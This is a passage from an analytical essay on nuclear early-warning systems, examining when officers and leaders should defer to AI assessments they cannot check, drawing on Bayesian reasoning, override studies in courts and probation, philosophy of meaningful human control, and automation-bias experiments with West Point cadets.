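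Other decisions have much lower thresholds. If moving the president to safety needlessly does a hundredth as much harm as failing to move in a real attack, the move is worthwhile when the probability of attack is only 1 percent. So at a prior of 1 in 1,000, an alarm that does not justify a launch still justifies moving the president to shelter and convening a conference of commanders. Putting bombers on alert is a harder case, because the other side can see it and may react.

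An officer who turns a 50 percent chance into "attack" or "no attack" has applied a threshold of her own, which may not be the president's. A report that gave the machine's result, her own result and the sources behind each would let the president apply any threshold. A hurried voice conference may not leave time for that much detail.

### Requiring both to agree

A simple safeguard is to treat an attack as confirmed only when both the machine and the officer report one. Dual phenomenology, the American two-source rule, has the same form. In the example, a false alarm now requires both to be wrong, which happens in one of every 100,000 quiet cases (0.001 × 0.01). But the rule misses an attack if either of them does, which happens in about 1.1 percent of attacks (1 − 0.999 × 0.99). Compared with the machine alone, false alarms are 100 times rarer and missed attacks 11 times more common.

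If a mistaken launch is 100 times worse than a failure to respond, that exchange is worthwhile unless the chance of an attack was already above about 91 percent. The result looks less impressive over many cases. If each of the roughly 6,500 potential missile events that US crews track each month counted as a case, a machine with the example's error rate would produce 78 false alarms a year, and the agreement rule would let one through about every 15 months.

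The rule also depends heavily on the officer's errors being independent of the machine's. If half of the machine's false alarms also mislead the officer, joint false alarms happen about once in 2,000 cases, 50 times as often as they would if the errors were independent. The rule is useless or worse if the officer has no separate evidence to check. If she always agrees, the machine decides alone. If she rejects one alarm in five without evidence, the rule removes only a fifth of the false alarms and misses about 20 percent of real attacks.

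### What a good average can hide

So far the machine's accuracy has been the same in every case. Suppose instead that it is right 99.9 percent of the time in ordinary cases but only half the time in a crisis, when the enemy is jamming sensors and moving forces. If crisis cases made up 1 in 10,000 of its tests, they would raise its overall error rate only from 0.1 percent to about 0.105 percent. In a million tests, there would be about 1,050 errors instead of 1,000. Chance alone commonly moves such a count by 30 or so, so an evaluator could easily overlook the difference.

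An officer deciding whether to defer needs to know how accurate the machine is in crises, and its average accuracy over all cases does not show this, even when measured correctly. If the machine is wrong half the time in a crisis, whether or not there is an attack, its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change her estimate of the probability of attack. Evaluators can find this weakness only by scoring crisis cases separately, and they need enough of those cases for a reliable score.

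The rule of three shows how many error-free tests are needed to support a claimed error rate. If a system has an error rate of p, the chance that it passes n tests without an error is (1 − p) to the power n. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives a value of p close to 3/n, so after n error-free tests one can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is no higher than 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note for surgeons, credits the rule to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983. The note uses it to warn surgeons against assuming that an operation is safe because none of their patients has yet come to harm.

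By this rule, 100 crisis tests without a mistake are compatible with an error rate of 3 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take 3,000 tests without a mistake. About 80 real tracks, the likely number in Northrop Grumman's filter trial, are compatible with a miss rate of almost 4 percent. The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the case that matters. Two hundred missiles fired by one country on one night are closer to a single test of a surprise attack than to 200. No test has involved a real nuclear attack, so the rule sets no limit on the error rate for recognising one.

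Using an upper limit as a best estimate can mislead. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious upper bounds may backfire when people use them in later decisions. Suppose a machine has produced no false alarm in 100 quiet crisis cases and detects nearly every attack. If the prior probability of attack is 1 in 1,000, an analyst who assumes the 3 percent upper limit for the false alarm rate will conclude that an alarm means a 3 percent chance of attack. Underestimating the chance of attack in this way is cautious when deciding whether to launch, but could be reckless when deciding whether to move the president to safety.

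Winkler and his co-authors recommend a Bayesian estimate, which starts from an initial belief about the error rate and updates it on the tests. They add that supposedly neutral starting beliefs can lead to conflicting advice. Treating every error rate as equally likely at the outset, a common choice, would put the machine's false-alarm rate near 1 in 100 and the chance of attack after an alarm at about 9 percent. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, would put that chance at about 17 percent from the same 100 tests. They recommend using all the available information to form the starting belief and being "candid" about it. For a warning system, that means stating how much of the claimed accuracy comes from tests and how much from engineering judgment.

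### Meehl's broken leg

An officer sometimes has good reason to overrule a better predictor. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. A formula based on a professor's age, field and personality gives a 90 percent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Any sensible person would abandon that prediction on learning from his doctor that he has just broken his leg.

The override works because the fact is reliable and nearly decisive, and because the formula has not used it. In Bayesian terms, it is independent evidence with an extreme likelihood ratio. In the 1979 false alarm, knowing that a training tape was running would have been a broken leg of this kind. A feeling that the attack "looks wrong" usually would not be, unless the officer could say what looked wrong and why the machine had missed it.

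Meehl was nevertheless a leading advocate of formulas over expert judgment. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout rely partly on his 1996 review with William Grove for what they call a golden rule. It holds that, given the same evidence, simple statistical formulas predict social outcomes at least as reliably as human experts and usually more so. The rule does not cover a broken leg, because only the human has that evidence. In practice, though, people tend to see such exceptions more often than they occur.

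The best field evidence comes from courts. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again and recommended release or detention, and the judges overrode it in 18 percent of cases. The researchers compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from outcomes under lenient judges.

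Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by tossing a coin. The remaining 10 percent beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and used the information the algorithm had in much the same way. The difference seems to have been their use of information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker judges to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher toward low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had committed a serious violent crime while on release. An officer who had just read about an attack elsewhere might similarly overreact to an alarm.

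Probation officers show a similar pattern. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, examined 259,571 people under US federal supervision, whose officers could override a 15-item risk score. Officers did so in about 11 percent of cases, nearly always to raise the risk level. The study measured accuracy as the probability that someone who was later rearrested had been ranked as riskier than someone who was not, so guessing would give 0.5. Among the overridden cases, accuracy was 0.67 for the original scores and 0.56 for the officers' revised levels. Standing policies, mainly about sex offenders, accounted for just over half of the overrides. Where officers used their own discretion, accuracy fell less, from 0.67 to 0.63. More than half of the reasons they gave, such as drug problems or criminal history, were already in the score. A warning officer risks the same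 double-counting when she adjusts an assessment for political tension that it already includes.

Cohen and his colleagues do not fully answer one weakness in this study. Closer supervision may have prevented some crimes by people whom officers moved to a higher risk level, which would make good overrides look like mistakes. The researchers point out that the overall rearrest rate was 15 percent under both classifications, but both covered the same people, so the rate had to be the same. Strategic warning has the same problem when the warned side reacts. Other studies still found similar results. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* found that users of a risk tool in Ontario overrode it in 15.4 percent of cases, raising the risk level in 94.1 percent of those overrides, and that their revised levels generally predicted worse. Laboratory experiments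 on AI advice raise similar concerns about people who work with a better predictor. However, Angelova and colleagues cite research in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more.

Bail and probation scores already include the base rate of crime, but a raw missile alarm does not include the base rate of nuclear war. Every nuclear alarm so far has been false, so an officer who had rejected all of them would have a perfect record without any skill. The court studies are therefore evidence against overriding a well-calibrated probability, but not against doubting an alarm when attack was very unlikely to begin with.

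Cohen and his colleagues would use overrides sparingly but keep them, partly because officers who lose the power might manipulate the scores instead. Angelova and her co-authors suggest that the right policy depends on the skill of the person, with more discretion for those who use it well. A court can identify skilled judges because each judge in their study decided about 600 cases on average. A warning officer may never face a serious alarm, so her commanders would have no comparable record of her overrides. Judging her reason for an override is more practical than judging her skill. Before overriding, she could be required to name a specific fact, say how she knows it, and establish that the machine did not have it. Developers could make the last step easier by listing the system's inputs in advance.

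### What waiting is worth

If a check will arrive in a few minutes, the leader can wait for it instead of launching or standing down now. With the earlier prior of 1 in 10, the machine's alarm raises the odds of an attack to 111 to 1, just above the threshold, so a leader who had to choose at once would launch. But if a radar report is on its way that is also right 99 percent of the time, with errors independent of the machine's, launching now has an expected loss of 0.89 units, nearly all of it from the small chance of a mistaken launch. Waiting and launching only if the radar confirms the attack has an expected loss of about 0.02 units, plus any loss from the delay.

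Launching at once becomes the better choice only if the delay would destroy more than about 89 percent of the value of a prompt response. Waiting is worth less when the leader starts out more certain. With even prior odds, the alarm alone gives odds of 999 to 1, and waiting is better only if the delay would destroy less than about 9 percent of the response's value. Time is most valuable when the evidence has only just crossed the threshold, so measures that lengthen decision time can matter more than a modest gain in the machine's accuracy.

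If more time would not help officers check a warning and no other sensor can confirm or refute it, the only remaining test may be to wait and see whether warheads land. A leader can risk waiting only if enough forces and communications would survive an attack, and waiting would not protect people at the targets.

If a machine forecasts an attack next week, officers have time to check the forecast. They can work out which visible events should happen first if it is right, such as missile units leaving their bases by a certain day, and send people or satellites to look for them. If those signs are far more probable before an attack than in an ordinary week, seeing them makes an attack more probable, and not seeing them makes it less probable. An enemy may hide or stage the signs, so the likelihood ratio will seldom be extreme, but the search still gives officers independent evidence, which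 they could not get by rereading the forecast.

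## Arguments over whether a person who cannot check still exercises judgment

Suppose an officer receives an alarm from a system that is more accurate than she is, and she cannot finish an independent check before she must decide. If she would endorse any alarm, her approval adds nothing, because the outcome would be the same without her. If she rejects some alarms without grounds, she loses accuracy for no benefit. Human judgment is meaningful when the decision responds to the reasons in the case and could have gone the other way because of them. Neither approach meets this standard, because always agreeing rules out a different decision and refusing at random ignores the reasons.

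The dilemma leaves out reasons an officer may still have to doubt an alarm she cannot check. She may know that an attack was unlikely beforehand, or know about a training exercise, and a decision based on such a reason is a judgment. But developers can build a better system that accounts for the prior odds of an attack and the exercise schedule, and each such improvement removes one of her grounds for dissent and makes the dilemma harder to escape.

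### Control over the whole system

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners demanded that people rather than computers control decisions to use lethal force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave it a philosophical definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They agree that being present is not enough, since someone whose whole task is to press a button when a light comes on is "in the loop" but controls very little.

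Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. An agoraphobic who knows he should help someone in danger in the street but cannot go out is not responding to the reason he recognises. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but they are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the theory to processes that include machines and organisations as well as a human mind, and derive two conditions for meaningful control.

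One of their conditions, tracking, requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. They explain responding to facts with a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A warning system passes if it would have stayed silent had there been no attack and raised the alarm had there been one. As an example of failure, they describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

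The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to see that others may rightly hold her accountable for those effects.

These conditions offer a way out of the dilemma because they do not require the officer to exercise control at the moment of the alarm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss aircraft collision-avoidance systems, to which pilots defer by default in split-second emergencies. A pilot may override the system in certain situations, such as when the other pilot is obviously ignoring it. He exercises most of his judgment earlier, when he checks that the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do, or relies on others who have checked. A warning officer could likewise study the system's record and agree on grounds for override long before any alarm,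 then defer to the system without giving up her judgment.

This works for aircraft partly because engineers can stage near-collisions and see what the system does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, and no test can show that for a real nuclear attack. Tests on familiar cases are not enough, since the husky classifier would have passed them. The tracing condition looks easier for an opaque system to meet, because it requires someone to understand the system's capabilities but not its internal workings. But if the tests do not cover crises, nobody understands the system's capabilities in a crisis.

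If control can rest with the people who designed, tested and adopted the system, it does not require the officer's approval. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the scholar Roorda that a weapon could in principle be under meaningful control with no operator at the moment of attack, though they doubt that existing military procedures would ensure this. By the same reasoning, a state might claim control over a system that launched missiles automatically under rules its leaders had approved. Anyone who thinks human approval matters during the crisis itself needs a different argument.

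Later work refines the conditions but does not remove this problem. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on a distinction between reasons close to an action, such as the intention to brake now, and more distant aims. A system can follow the close reasons perfectly and still fail the distant ones. For example, a warning system might serve an officer's intention to report within a minute while working against her government's aim of never starting a nuclear war by mistake. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts the two conditions to scientific research and treats control as a matter of degree. On that view, an officer with one usable ground for override has more control than an officer with none, which describes most real posts better than the all-or-nothing dilemma does.

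### Control over advice

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that a person's authority to decide can become a "procedural façade" even when the system only advises. They extend meaningful human control to decision-support systems and use nuclear early warning as one of their two cases. Under their requirement, decision-makers must be able to assess whether the system's perceptual inferences are true, reach considered judgments about its recommendations, evaluate the likely effects of acting on them, and filter its advice. An officer who cannot check the system's assessment fails the first of these conditions, so by their standard she has no meaningful control, whatever her formal powers.

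Supporters of AI in early warning argue that faster processing would give leaders more time. Amoroso and his colleagues reply that people would have to spend the extra time verifying the output. A system's average accuracy doesn't show whether a particular alarm is one of its rare mistakes. Research on adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool AI systems, has found errors that a human observer would easily avoid. Because the processing is opaque, finding out why the system raised an alarm also takes time. A false alarm could start a nuclear war, so people must investigate every alarm, and this may use up the time the system saved.

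They give no estimate of either quantity. If the machine saved three minutes and a radar report was going to arrive anyway, the leader would really have gained time. Their argument also assumes that a person who probes an alarm can find the error. She might recognise a misread image if she saw it, but she could not find the error in a single verdict that combines data from several sensors.

A supporter could also object that officers make rare mistakes too, and by assumption make more of them than the machine, so it is unfair to demand verification only of the machine. But the American two-source rule already requires confirmation of any single sensor's report, however good the sensor. Amoroso and his colleagues ask that AI meet the same standard as existing systems, and a government that exempted AI because it was good would be lowering that standard.

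The other case Amoroso and his colleagues discuss is Israel's reported use of AI to select bombing targets in Gaza. According to investigations by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which relied on anonymous sources, one system raised the number of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. Another, called Lavender, marked people as suspected militants and made what the military regarded as errors in about 10 percent of cases. A source said officers spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets, just to make sure the person was male. Amoroso and his colleagues call this induced scarcity of time because it resulted from commanders' demands for output, whereas in nuclear warning the scarcity results from missile flight times.

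The officers in Gaza could have checked a target if their superiors had let them, so they did not face the pure dilemma. Their situation was closer to strategic warning, where an intelligence service might receive thousands of machine forecasts a day. Analysts could investigate any one forecast over several days, but if the service expected them to keep pace with the machine, they could not check most of the forecasts in practice. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* argues more generally that including a person does not make her effective when a system runs at a speed and scale far beyond human capabilities.

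Amoroso and his colleagues propose displays that slow people down at high-stakes decisions, a clear division of responsibility and training in "reflective skepticism". Slowing down would help with a forecast about next week, but hardly with an alarm that leaves ten minutes to decide. Training officers to doubt a system is useful if they also have some way to test it. If they don't, the training may only produce groundless refusals, the other half of the dilemma.

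### Authorities and advisers

Philosophers debated when to defer to a better judge long before AI. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies that debate to machines. One side, which Lange traces to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, defends pre-emption, the view that an authority's judgment should replace a person's own reasons on a question instead of being one more reason to weigh. The main support for pre-emption is the track-record argument, which holds that if the authority is right more often than you are, mixing in your own view will make you wrong more often.

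Suppose again that the machine is right 99.9 percent of the time and the officer 99 percent. If she substitutes her own reading for the machine's in one case out of ten, chosen at random, the overall error rate rises from 0.1 percent to 0.19 percent. On the pre-emption view, an officer who always endorses the machine has not failed, because she exercised her judgment when she recognised that it was more accurate, and adding her own opinion afterwards would be a mistake.

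Jennifer Lackey opposes this view and treats experts as advisers whose testimony is strong evidence to weigh with everything else. She objects that people who set aside their own reasons may be unable to notice when an authority has led them astray. Lange thinks this objection is even stronger for AI. A human expert may hesitate, contradict himself or break the standards of his field, whereas an AI system may show no such signs. Users may also assume that a system with an excellent record has already considered whatever they know. An officer who knew about a training exercise might keep quiet because she assumed the computer had allowed for it.

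Lange's own rule is to defer by default, but to withhold or revisit deference when the case lies outside the domain where evaluators validated the system, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable source disagrees, or when the user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. He suggests that the user might give the system that evidence and ask for a new assessment, as well as weighing it herself.

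This may be the most useful reply to the dilemma for an officer on duty. She cannot judge whether an attack is under way, but she may be able to judge whether to trust the machine in this case. She can decide either way based on reasons, so her decision meets the definition of meaningful human judgment even though she never checks the alarm itself.

How much judgment this leaves the officer depends on details that Lange does not settle for warning systems. If the machine is superhuman, no officer counts as a comparably reliable source, though a second AI system might if its errors were independent. The limits of the validated domain are even harder to settle. The officer should never defer if the domain is "nuclear attacks", which no test has covered, but should nearly always defer if it is "missile launches".

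A single alarm belongs to many groups, such as all detected launches, launches in wartime and launches by this particular state, and the system's accuracy may differ in each. Philosophers of probability call the difficulty of choosing among such groups the reference class problem. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that there is no generally accepted way to pick the right group, so even a well-calibrated risk score does not by itself give the probability in an individual case. Someone has to decide in advance which past cases count as similar enough. That decision may matter more than anything the officer does during an alarm, and people have time to argue about it.

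Both sides of the dispute would have the officer accept the machine's result if she has no independent evidence, but the adviser view is right if she has some. Lange adds that watching for exceptions would keep human experts in practice. That is plausible for doctors, but less so for warning officers, who rarely face a serious alarm.

### Justified belief in an opaque system

The dilemma assumes that an officer who cannot check an assessment has no good reason of her own to believe it. Reliabilists in epistemology reject this assumption. They hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain the process. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), which discusses reliabilism in a military setting, compares reliable beliefs to the readings of a thermometer.

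The version most relevant to AI is computational reliabilism. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) argues that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. Nobody has to see how it reached that particular output. An early statement of the theory, *Grounds for trust* (2019), defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if the person cannot survey all the steps of its justification at that time. The same system can therefore be opaque to the officer, who has eight minutes, but not to an engineer who has a year, and the officer can rely on what the engineer established.

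Durán asks for more than accuracy. He discusses a neural network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored about 0.95 on a standard accuracy measure. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that the network had not just memorised its examples. Durán still finds no justification for believing someone is a criminal based on his face, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that the network did not represent.

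He therefore judges reliability by the algorithm's technical performance, its connection to established science and expert knowledge, and its survival of debate, testing and replication by a wider community. A system that detects launches has a strong connection to science, because physicists understand why rockets give off heat and how missiles fall. A system that infers an enemy's intentions from thousands of intelligence reports has no comparable theory behind it. Both would do poorly on open debate, because governments keep warning systems secret. Classified reviews could fill some of the gap, but outsiders could not replicate the results.

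Durán accepts that a reliable algorithm will sometimes be wrong, so an officer could be fully justified in believing a false alarm. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) restates the theory and adds that reliability comes in degrees and depends on context. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) says that a model's developers and the authorities that use it are responsible for showing that it is reliable. On that view, the officer doesn't have to prove the machine's reliability during an alarm, but someone must have done so beforehand.

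Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, thinks this sets the standard too low. Reliability can justify a belief, he argues, but people should not act on an output without further inquiry unless they are in a position to know that it is right. He compares some AI outputs to a legal puzzle. If the Blue Bus company runs 80 percent of a city's buses, it probably owned the bus that caused an unwitnessed crash, but a court shouldn't hold it liable on that figure alone, because the figure has no direct connection to the crash.

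Vandenburgh adopts an account on which knowledge requires that a belief could not easily have been false. A person who reads the right time off a stopped clock is right by luck, since the same method would have misled her a few minutes later. He describes a medical system with a similar weakness. It detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays partly from the space above patients' shoulders, which happened to differ between its two sources of images.

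Under Vandenburgh's standard, an alarm based on a plume and a matching radar track could count as knowledge, because those signals come from the missiles themselves. A forecast of an attack based on similarities between present conditions and those before past wars is closer to the Blue Bus statistic. An alarm during heavy jamming might also fail the standard, however good the system's overall record.

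The obvious objection to requiring knowledge before acting is that a leader cannot always wait for it, and doing nothing is also a decision. The requirement is demanding but coherent for launching nuclear weapons, and reckless for moving the president to safety. It is mainly useful before a crisis, when developers can alter a system's inputs to test whether it responds to missiles or to something that merely accompanied them in training. Officers would then have better grounds for trusting an alarm they could not check.

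### Facts for the machine, the choice for the leader

Another answer is to divide the work so that the machine determines whether an attack is under way and the president decides how to respond. An officer or leader who defers to the machine on the facts then gives up no more freedom than a person who believes a thermometer.

Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, made the case for going further in his conversation with Vaddi and McGuire. He said he would choose a Waymo, a self-driving taxi, over an ordinary human driver every time, and he expected that in five or ten years AI would also gather and interpret intelligence better than a sleep-deprived 25-year-old. Vaddi thought that was probably right, but said "nuclear weapons use is inherently a political decision". He argued that a president has to judge whether the enemy's people would fight on and what the political consequences would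 be, and brings his own experience and feelings to the decision. If analysis were enough, Vaddi said, governments could have fed a war plan into a computer long ago.

Schneider's analogy is a good argument for deferring to a machine on facts but a weaker one for deferring on a launch. Most people agree on what a safe journey is, and a company can count its crashes. But people who agree on every fact about an attack may still disagree about whether to retaliate, and there is no record of good and bad nuclear decisions to score a machine against. Schneider seemed to accept this when he discussed the strike on Iran's leadership. He said a computer might be 97 percent certain that a bomb would kill the supreme leader but could not predict with much certainty who would succeed him.

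Vaddi's reply, however, applies only to the decision to use nuclear weapons, and gives an officer no reason to keep making her own assessment of whether missiles are in flight. McGuire's case for human control is also narrow. He argues that leaving the first use of nuclear weapons to the president burdens the president with only a few very stressful minutes, while automating it would add great risk for minimal benefit. Once nuclear weapons are in use, he expects leaders to delegate many decisions, perhaps some to AI. An advantage of his argument is that it does not depend on presidents judging better than machines.

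The remaining question is whether a leader still has a real choice once the facts seem settled. Suppose a trusted system reports with near-certainty that 300 missiles are heading for American silos. The president could launch at once, wait for the warheads to land, retaliate later from submarines, or limit the response in the hope of ending the war. He might choose differently if the missiles were heading for cities, or if the enemy had just offered a ceasefire. Because his decision would depend on such reasons, he would still be exercising judgment even if he were certain of the attack.

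Other arrangements would leave him less to decide. If he had already resolved to launch whenever an attack was confirmed, the alarm would only trigger his earlier decision, and whoever set its threshold would share in that decision. Designers could also narrow his choice by having the system recommend a response. Lin imagines an automated chain that runs from the sensors to a high-confidence recommendation for the national leader, who would technically be in the loop but would have no information except what the AI supplied. Even a supposed finding of fact can settle much of the decision if it includes a claim that the attack was deliberate. A president who receives a report of launches and trajectories has more left to decide than one who receives an assessment of the enemy's intentions and a list of targets.

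Better warnings might also take away a useful excuse. In the past, people reluctant to start a nuclear war could say they doubted the alarm, and Schneider finds some comfort in the American and Soviet personnel who chose to wait. Lin argues that wisdom, compassion and mercy have a place in nuclear decisions, though he is unsure whether computers will always lack them. A leader who accepted the machine's assessment could still decline to retaliate out of mercy, but he would have to defend that choice openly to his advisers with only minutes left. This might make restraint rarer, but that is a guess about psychology that philosophical argument cannot settle.

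### Who answers for a mistake nobody could have caught

If an officer defers to a false alarm and a war follows, it is hard to say whom to blame. She trusted a system with better judgment than her own, the leader relied on the best assessment available, and the developers may have tested the system as well as anyone could. Philosophers call such cases responsibility gaps. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe one way such a gap can arise with autonomous weapons. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine.

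Tracing can close some of these gaps by basing responsibility on an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink, knowing that he would drive. Officials also make an early choice with foreseeable risks when they adopt a warning system that nobody can check in a crisis, for missiles that must launch within minutes or be lost. They could not excuse themselves by pointing out that the officer had no alternative, because they put her in that position.

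Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. Similarly, a government that adopts a system with a known error rate of 1 in 1,000 has accepted responsibility for those errors. But if no reasonable test would have revealed a flaw, nobody may deserve moral blame for it, and it would be unfair to invent a culprit. The law can sometimes impose liability without fault, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and the opportunity to act otherwise.

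The state's legal position is also unsettled. Amoroso and colleagues raise the question of "putative" self-defence, in which a state uses force because it believes, in good faith but wrongly, that an armed attack is under way. Lawyers have debated whether such a mistake can excuse the state, but they have focused mostly on cyberattacks and written little about nuclear warning. A state that had knowingly given up the means of checking an alarm would arguably have a weaker claim to an honest mistake than one whose checks had failed.

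Fear of blame can also give officers a motive to defer that has nothing to do with the evidence. Amoroso and his colleagues cite the worry that an operator who overrides a machine "will be personally blamed if the override goes wrong", whereas one who accepts bad advice can blame the AI. Commanders who want officers to override on good grounds would have to protect those who give a specific reason and turn out to be wrong.

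An officer who cannot check a warning assessment still has duties of her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that users must find out beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this unduly difficult. An officer who has studied the system's failures and agreed to the rules for deferring to it shares responsibility for following them. If secrecy rules keep the test results from her, she cannot carry out her duty to find out, and the responsibility falls mainly on the people who withheld them.

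## Experiments on how people use AI advice they cannot verify

An officer can agree to sensible rules for deferring to a machine and still break them during an alarm. Psychologists have studied two ways this happens. One is automation bias, in which people accept a machine's wrong advice or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a warning centre, this could turn a false alarm into a launch. The other is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's correct advice, and it could lead officers to dismiss a real attack.

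Researchers have tested both on doctors, students, online volunteers and, recently, military cadets. Most of these people could try to work out the answer themselves from the evidence. An officer who receives an assessment she cannot check does not have that option, so each experiment only partly matches her situation.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants decided from the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they completed ten timed rounds. The first five timed rounds were easy, with ten seconds to answer and a partly obscured picture. In the last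 five, participants had seven seconds and could not see one of the three features at all.

Participants gave an answer, received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers also described the adviser as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being tested. Participants received no advice in about one round in nine. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

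The researchers measured automation bias by counting the easy rounds in which someone switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. Cadets did so in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 percent) and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent). But those totals seem to include every easy round with AI advice, even though the AI could mislead someone only when its advice was wrong. (For cadets, 236 people with five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44 percent of rounds gives about 519.) A separate statistical model used only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. In that model, the estimated chance of following wrong advice was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

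Cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as civilians on either measure. The model's figure is more useful to an officer's commanders because it estimates how often a false alarm would change someone's mind. But it is still too low as a measure of persuasion. Someone who has already made the same mistake as the AI cannot switch to it, so the rate among people who started with the right answer must be higher.

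The choice of denominator matters even more for algorithm aversion. Kahn and her colleagues counted cadets as rejecting correct advice in 44.4 percent of all rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent, and concluded that people were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. But if the advice was right in half of the rounds, cadets "rejected" correct advice about 89 percent of the time they received it. Distrust can hardly explain a rate that high. The count apparently includes everyone who did not change their answer, and many of them would already have had the right one, since cadets had got 77 percent of the practice rounds right.

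| Easy rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after right advice, as a share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| The same, as a share of rounds with right advice (if half the advice was right) | about 89% | about 90% |

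The researchers acknowledge that people may have kept their answers out of confidence in them rather than distrust of the advice. The 45 percent figure is therefore poor evidence that officers would reject a correct warning.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain why the cadets resisted wrong advice better, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task than the civilians, who got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing between two answers. However, practice scores did not predict automation bias in the model. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were also volunteers. Of the 529 whom the course director invited, 236 took part, for bonus points worth 0.1 percent of the course.

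Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was not (8.5 percent of rounds against 4.6 percent). Civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and her colleagues take this as a sign that cadets had well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, the description was no guide to accuracy, because both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong. A superhuman warning system would also come certified as well tested. Future officers seem likely to give weight to that certification, and during an alarm they would have no way to tell whether it was deserved.

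### When the answer was out of sight

The main analysis left out the hard rounds, in which one feature was hidden and participants could not see whether the AI was right. That was reasonable in a study of bias, since it would be unfair to call people biased for following advice they could not test. But these rounds most resemble an uncheckable alarm, and the appendix gives no separate results for them. So the evidence that the cadets resisted wrong advice comes only from rounds where they could see it was wrong.

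The only published result on the hard rounds comes from the larger survey that supplied the civilians. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the same task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants who received advice changed their answers 23 percent of the time. In hard rounds they were 3.5 percentage points more likely to change after advice from the AI, and 4.1 points more likely after advice from a human analyst. Participants therefore relied slightly more on advice when part of the evidence was hidden, and the increase was no larger for AI advice than for human advice.

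That increase is small and hard to interpret. The hard rounds always came after the easy ones, allowed three seconds less and hid a feature, so the effects of practice, haste and missing evidence cannot be separated. Horowitz and Kahn also did not report whether people in hard rounds switched toward right answers or wrong ones. Because the advice was right only half the time, following it blindly could not help or hurt anyone on average. With a superhuman adviser, following the advice would be the best policy in the hard rounds.

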